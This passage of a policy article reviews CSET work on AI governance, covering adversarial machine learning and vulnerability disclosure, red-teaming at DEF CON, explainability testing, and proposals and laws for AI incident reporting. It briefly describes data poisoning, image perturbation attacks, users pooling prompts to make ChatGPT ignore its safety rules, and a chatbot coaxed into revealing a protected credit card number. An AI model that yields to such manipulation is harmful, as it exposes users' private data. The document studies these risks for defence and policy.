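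Frase also worked on the framework outside CSET. According to her CSET biography, she was an unpaid adviser to Open Loop, a Meta project on technology policy, on how to implement NIST's guidance. Official profiles of the framework also followed. NIST's archived page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) lists one for generative AI, released in July 2024, and a State Department profile on AI and human rights.

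### AI in election offices

In December 2023, Frase and Hoffmann published an article with Edgardo Cortés and Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. It examined the benefits and risks of using AI in election administration, according to CSET's *Safeguards for Using Artificial Intelligence in Election Administration* (2023). Election offices were already using machine learning for preliminary signature matching.

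Norden had made his own recommendations a month earlier in a statement to US senators, *AI Insight Forum* (Norden, 2023). He asked for federal standards and a certification process so that election officials could identify systems that met a minimum level, and for audits and monitoring once the systems were in use. He also wanted Congress to fund a NIST profile for AI in elections. Local offices are often short of staff and money, so a shared profile would spare each county from working out its own limits.

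Some later uses carry much less risk than signature matching. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *AI Case Studies* (2026) describes officials using AI to forecast turnout and draft minutes of public meetings. Staff checked that the motions in the minutes were correct.

### Do attacks on AI need their own rules?

In July 2022 CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held a workshop on adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can deliberately manipulate AI systems. An attacker might plant bad examples in training data, or alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference but the software misreads it. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reported the results. Frase was one of its 17 authors, who did not all endorse every recommendation.

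The main policy question was whether existing cybersecurity processes could handle such weaknesses. When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually tell the company privately and give it time to write a patch. The flaw then gets a reference number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

AI fits this process badly in some respects. A developer may have to fix a weakness by retraining the model, which can be expensive, can worsen its ordinary performance and may not work. Some companies update their models so often that an attack, or a defence against it, works on one version but not the next. It can also be unclear what counts as an attack. For example, a person who wears sunglasses to avoid facial recognition is manipulating the system, but not really hacking it.

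Most participants still thought the existing processes were broad enough to cover many AI vulnerabilities and saw no need for separate AI processes. They recommended that companies share information about attacks and that US agencies explain how their cybersecurity rules apply to AI. They advised against new anti-hacking laws for the time being. They also wanted the government to provide testbeds and audits as well as standards, as it already did with a voluntary test of facial recognition software, and to fund open-source security tools. One participant said that adding a machine learning model to a product takes two lines of code, while "adding defenses can take hundreds".

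The workshop participants reached no consensus on disclosure, and this weakens their case for keeping the existing processes for AI, because disclosure is one of the main steps. Companies and researchers keep a flaw secret for a while because a patch is coming. One participant argued that if no patch is possible, longer secrecy might protect the public. Another replied that users should know about the danger so they can protect themselves.

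The group also had few real attacks to study. By September 2022 the authors knew of only one entry in the US national vulnerability database that concerned a machine learning model. More attacks appeared after ChatGPT came out in November, when users began working together on prompts that made it ignore its safety rules.

### Red-teaming and the advice to NIST

In August 2023, hackers at the DEF CON convention tried to make chatbots misbehave in a contest with 20 challenges. New England Public Media's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) describes a competitor who got a chatbot to give away a credit card number that it had instructions to protect. Frase had warned beforehand that one event would not be enough, but she expected it to let skilled people test the systems "in one kind of big burst", CSET reported.

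A brief exercise of this kind can show that a weakness exists, but not how often ordinary users will run into it or whether a repair will survive the next update. DEF CON's organisers later called one-off exercises insufficient and wanted a system like CVE to track AI flaws over time, according to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025). Their view supports Frase's caution and the Stanford workshop's preference for adapting existing cybersecurity tools.

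CSET's assessment and cybersecurity teams gave NIST more detailed advice in February 2024, when the agency was preparing guidelines under Biden's order. CSET (2024) recommended that red-teamers examine the larger system, how people interact with it and the setting in which it operates, as well as the prompts people type into a model. A chatbot that is harmless by itself might leak private records once a company connects it to a customer database.

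The teams distinguished between red-teaming by a developer's own staff, by outside experts directed by the developer, and by a fully independent organisation. They wanted all three for the most advanced models and for any safety-critical system. Independent testers have less reason to overlook a problem, but they still depend on the developer for access.

In its response, CSET also advised NIST to judge the seriousness of an error by the number of people exposed as well as the intensity of the harm, since a minor error that affects a large population for years can matter a great deal. Early work on the AI Incident Database suggested that severity levels for different kinds of harm, such as financial and physical, are not easy to compare.

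### Do researchers test what users need?

Two years after Frase's agenda, CSET looked at how researchers evaluate AI's ability to explain its output, a quality governments often ask for. In *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, Narayanan, Schoeberl and Rudner (2025) reviewed research papers on recommendation systems, AI that suggests films or products. These systems often give users explanations, according to CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Putting Explainable AI to the Test"*.

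The papers used the terms "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently and did not clearly distinguish them. They evaluated systems through case studies, comparisons with other systems, adjustments to a system's settings, surveys, and tests in operation. According to CSET, they strongly favoured checks of correctness (whether a system does what its designers specified) over checks of effectiveness (whether its explanations help people).

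Testing whether an explanation is correct is different from testing whether it helps the user. This is close to the distinction between developmental and operational testing that Frase knew from the Pentagon. For example, a film service might correctly report that it recommended a thriller because the viewer had watched three others, even if knowing this doesn't help the viewer choose.

The finding is good evidence of a gap in published research on one type of system, but weaker evidence about what companies do, because they don't always publish their evaluations. It also may not apply to medical or military AI, where the users and stakes differ. The study encourages policymakers to set clear standards and invest in AI safety expertise.

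### The missing work on AI enablers

Frase planned research on "AI enablers", the tools that make AI quicker or easier to build, but CSET appears to have published nothing devoted to them. Neither the publications listed with her biography nor those on CSET's page for the research line include a paper on the subject.

Her concern that a weak tool could pass its faults to many products did reappear in other work. Narayanan and colleagues raised it about applications built on a shared model. Musser and colleagues found that many machine learning libraries, the ready-made code developers use to build systems, favour speed and small gains in performance over security by default. Both support her reason for studying enablers, but neither shows which tools federal agencies were buying or how well those tools were tested.

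## Proposals for reporting AI incidents, 2023 to 2026

Frase also studied how governments could learn from faults that tests and standards fail to catch before an AI system goes into use. She and Ren Bin Lee Dixon, an AI policy analyst, wrote three papers on who should report AI incidents and what the reports should contain. They wanted the reports to include more detail than the public databases could get from news stories.

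In *AI Incident Collection*, a 2023 explainer, Frase and Dixon described the spread of AI as a global experiment and recommended an observational study, in which researchers record what happens without controlling the conditions. They wanted several triggers for reporting, each with its own deadline and level of detail. After a death, for example, a company might file the basic facts quickly and add an analysis of the cause later. Nobody would have to report a robot vacuum cleaner stuck on the stairs. Police, however, might have to report every AI incident, even minor ones.

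Frase and Dixon used American bank reports to show that the most structured data is not always the most useful. Banks must file a highly structured form for any transaction above $10,000, and criminals found ways to move money without triggering it. A later form, for suspicious activity, has free-text fields and categories that the Treasury updates as new schemes appear. Its data is harder to analyse but much better for detecting new kinds of crime. A form for AI incidents with only fixed categories would likewise miss unforeseen harms.

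### The federated hybrid of 2024

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, turned this outline into a policy proposal with three channels:

- **Mandatory reporting:** the law requires organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency.
- **Voluntary reporting:** people and organisations may report other incidents, usually to an agency or a professional body.
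- **Citizen reporting:** members of the public, journalists and watchdogs report harm they have suffered or noticed.

Mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public are each meant to make up for the weaknesses of the others. Mandatory reports are more consistent, but they miss whatever the law does not cover. Organisations that report voluntarily may leave out what embarrasses them. The public can spot new kinds of harm early but rarely knows what went wrong inside the system.

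Dixon and Frase called their design "federated" because one central authority would set minimum requirements and other bodies would adapt them. They cited healthcare as an example of what happens without such a minimum. More than half the US states require hospitals to report serious events based on one national list, but some states have edited the list or used it only as a starting point, so nobody can simply add up the states' figures to get a national total.

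Dixon and Frase also proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. To aid investigations, AI systems might carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would save a "snapshot" of the model's technical data and its surroundings during an incident. They acknowledged that companies would worry about trade secrets and security.

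### How strong is the evidence for mandatory reporting?

The 2024 paper cites figures from two reporting systems that covered New York hospitals. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events from 1998 to 2003. Over a similar period, a voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals nationally, received 176 reports from the state. The mandatory system's count was about 63 times as high, but the two systems may not have counted the same kind of event. The Joint Commission collects reports of "sentinel events", which cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. Dixon and Frase do not define New York's adverse events.

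If one in ten of New York's events was serious enough to be a sentinel event, the mandatory system recorded about 1,100 of them, roughly six times the voluntary system's 176. If only one in a hundred was, it recorded about 110, fewer than the voluntary system. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which less than 1 percent of reported incidents caused major harm, although that study also included incidents that hurt nobody. Mandatory reporting probably captured more in New York, but these figures are not enough to tell how much more.

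Dixon and Frase also credit New York's data with making patients safer. The state used it to write new protocols in 2001, and cases of surgery or other procedures on the wrong patient or body part fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With so few cases, the drop could easily be due to chance.

Their crash figures compare investigations with mandatory reports. From 2016 to 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report such crashes, and it recorded 522 between July 2021 and May 2023. The agency chose which crashes to investigate, but under the order it also received reports of crashes it might never have examined. The number of cars with these systems was also growing. A fair test would compare reports per mile driven before and after the order. The order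 almost certainly gave the agency more information, but not necessarily 12 times as much.

Dixon and Frase admired the clear deadlines in new US cybersecurity rules. Banks, for instance, must notify their regulator within 36 hours, and operators of critical infrastructure would have 72 hours to report a substantial attack. But Wei and Heim cite cybersecurity as a warning, because 22 federal agencies had created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Compulsory reports were still inconsistent, which weakens cybersecurity as a model but strengthens the argument for a common minimum.

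Wei and Heim also cite better evidence that mandatory reporting can change behaviour, a 2023 study by Kesari that measured harm to consumers rather than the number of reports filed. Kesari found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13 percent.

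### What a report should contain

In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) listed nine components of a mandatory report. Citizens could fill in a shorter version. The list drew on 12 databases and documents about AI harm, and on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity.

One of their examples is a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which spread on social media in May 2023 and briefly moved the stock market. A report on it might look like this:

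| Component | What the form asks for | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident or near miss | Incident, because harm occurred |
| Type of harm | One or more of seven categories, from physical to psychological | Economic and financial; public interest |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors and other factors | Someone passed off the image as real, and a financial news site repeated it. |
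| Severity factors | How acute, lasting, frequent and reversible the harm was, how many people it reached, whether it fell unequally, and whether they could opt out | A brief fall in share prices; investors could not opt out. |
| Technical information | Documents describing the system, the model and its training data | Blank unless someone identifies the image generator |
| Context and circumstances | Purpose, sector, dates, place, reporter and existing safeguards | Image generation; media and finance; May 2023; United States |
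| Entities and individuals | The AI's provider and operator, and the people affected | The image's creator and the toolmaker, if known; investors, who were not users of the tool |
| Incident response | What people did about it | Experts exposed the image as a fake. |
| Ethical impact | An assessment with an international tool, such as UNESCO's | To follow later |

The form works best when a company reports on its own product. For the fake image, it is unclear who would have to file. The toolmaker may not know that its product made the image, and the person who does know has a strong reason to keep quiet. An investigator might find some of the missing information, but a legal duty to report has little effect when the responsible party is anonymous.

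The form also doesn't settle the threshold for reporting. In 2023 Frase and Dixon asked for "clearly defined" triggers. The 2024 paper left the definition of a reportable incident to further study, and in 2025 they suggested that regulators could refine the scope once they had more data. They also postponed a severity scale. But regulators can't enforce a duty to report without some threshold, so they would have to start with a provisional one.

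According to Wei and Heim, carmakers exploited vague requirements to avoid handing over documents about defects. One company denied that a problem concerned safety and later issued a recall for it. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) offers a narrower design, limited to national security. AI providers would define in advance which events count as incidents, then promptly report any to a government agency. This approach makes the duty to report clearer but leaves out most everyday harm.

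### How the definitions moved

In 2024 Dixon and Frase kept the 2023 framework's requirement of a direct link between the AI and the harm. In 2025 they adopted the OECD's definition, under which an AI system may lead to harm "directly or indirectly". This makes it easier to include cases like the fake explosion, in which the loss also depended on how traders reacted, but it doesn't limit how indirect the link may be. A company facing penalties needs to know beforehand which incidents it must report, so it can't settle such cases one at a time as a researcher building a database can.

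They also replaced CSET's division of harms into tangible and intangible with the OECD's seven categories. They considered the division more flexible but thought a more descriptive list would help regulators combine their data. The new list includes psychological harm, which CSET's annotators had not tracked.

What counted as a near miss also changed. Under the 2023 framework, the self-driving car that ran a red light at an empty intersection was only a harm issue. In 2025 Dixon and Frase classified an almost identical case, a car that misses a stop sign with no other cars at the intersection, as a near miss. They reserved "hazard" for an unsafe condition that has not yet led to an event. By these definitions, the fault in the car's software is a hazard, and each time the car runs a stop sign is a near miss.

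The change has legal consequences because Dixon and Frase would require companies to report near misses but generally leave the reporting of hazards voluntary. If each of a company's 1,000 cars ran one stop sign a month at an empty intersection, the company would have to file 12,000 reports a year under the 2025 definition, but none if the law covered only harm and near misses as the 2023 framework defined them.

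Some of those reports would be useful, but near misses could overwhelm the reporting system. Dixon and Frase excluded hazards partly to avoid overloading it, and Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm. Wei and Heim also find that mandatory rules in other industries generally cover severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. A regulator could reduce the burden by asking for one report per fault, with a count of how often it occurred.

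### Why shared reporting has not emerged

McGregor, the AI Incident Database's founder, had hoped that companies and governments would build and share their own collections. Eight years after he began, he wrote in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) that this had not happened as he had hoped.

He blamed legal liability for companies' reluctance. An AI incident record documents harm, and someone suing the company may be able to obtain it. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. The companies that best understand their failures therefore have a strong reason not to record them. Many do collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

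Collecting data that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits is politically difficult for governments, and regulators have no tradition of tracking harm from software as they do for other products. Security incidents are easier to track because governments have long helped share information about software vulnerabilities, and people broadly accept that this benefits both companies and the public. McGregor advised governments to begin with AI security incidents, label them as such, and expand to other harms once they have the staff and systems to handle them. He advised companies to have their lawyers turn internal incident reports into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability.

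A survey that Wei and Heim cite supports his point about liability. In it, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. In 2023, Frase and Dixon had listed industry's fear of repercussions as a drawback of mandatory reporting, but their 2024 recommendations include no protection from lawsuits, which is a serious gap because their plan depends partly on voluntary reports.

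CSET's case for collecting a broad range of incidents is also strong. Dixon and Frase criticised a federal advisory committee for proposing to collect reports only of severe, concrete harm, because that would exclude discrimination. A system limited to security incidents would miss even more. It would have omitted the Arkansas algorithm that cut home-care hours and the British visa software, because neither case involved an attack on an AI system.

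McGregor, who reviewed the 2024 paper before publication, also wants governments to cover all harms eventually. He differs from Dixon and Frase mainly on where to begin. Starting with security, as he proposes, is easier politically, but agencies may then build forms and habits that suit nothing else. McGregor acknowledges that security methods fit other incidents badly. A government could reduce this risk by starting with security reports but using broader definitions from the outset.

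### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They cite Dixon and Frase for the federated design and present it as one option alongside more centralised systems. The US Coast Guard, for example, runs a single contact point that passes reports of chemical spills and rail accidents to the right agency.

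Their cases support using several reporting channels. US aviation authorities receive reports of an estimated 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent.

Citizen reporting to a government agency may reach fewer people than CSET hoped. In a European Commission poll, 81 percent of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, and only 10 percent told an authority. Dixon and Frase excluded complaints to companies. A rule requiring companies to pass on serious complaints would bring many of these cases into the system.

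Reporting can serve two purposes, learning from failures and holding companies responsible for them, but these are hard to combine. Wei and Heim found few systems that do both, because people are less candid with an agency that can punish them. Dixon and Frase wanted their investigators to find root causes and "keep AI actors accountable". The transport board they used as a model has no regulatory power, which has made companies more willing to cooperate with it.

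NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs aviation's best-known voluntary reporting system and removes names from the reports. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs a similar programme for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as readily as airlines, because developers compete fiercely and already withhold technical information. The rail programme shows that confidentiality alone is not enough to get companies to take part, which favours a legal duty to report the worst incidents and a separate, protected channel for near misses.

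### What the law requires in late 2026

China and the European Union were the first to adopt reporting mandates that cover general-purpose AI. China's 2023 rules require providers to report illegal content to the authorities and to give users a way to complain. Dixon and Frase noted that this emphasis on rule-breaking could miss attacks and technical weaknesses.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including violations of fundamental rights, to national authorities. Providers may send an initial report and complete it later. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The reporting duty will therefore probably have little practical effect before then. The Act's rules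 for general-purpose models do not depend on the high-risk category.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, also requires some reports to the authorities. Neither law sets up the broad system that CSET proposed. McGregor writes that both cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases, and that no infrastructure yet exists to collect and share the data at scale.

In Congress, the bill closest to McGregor's advice is H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which members of both parties introduced on 18 June. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST support voluntary reporting of AI "flaws" and set up a national database or adapt an existing one. A flaw need not have caused any harm, so the bill covers much of what Dixon and Frase would call hazards. For incidents, NIST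 would only convene interested groups to define terms and judge whether voluntary tracking is useful and worth the cost. NIST would report to Congress within three years.

The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously. It had also approved a similar bill in 2024, according to the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross' *Passed Out of House Science Committee*, but that bill never became law. Other House proposals would require reporting, but only from developers of frontier models. One, introduced in June, would require them to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, proposed in July, would set national rules for incident reporting and audits that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for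 advanced AI* (2026).

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Even if H.R. 9333 passes, it will not require a company to tell the government when its AI harms someone.
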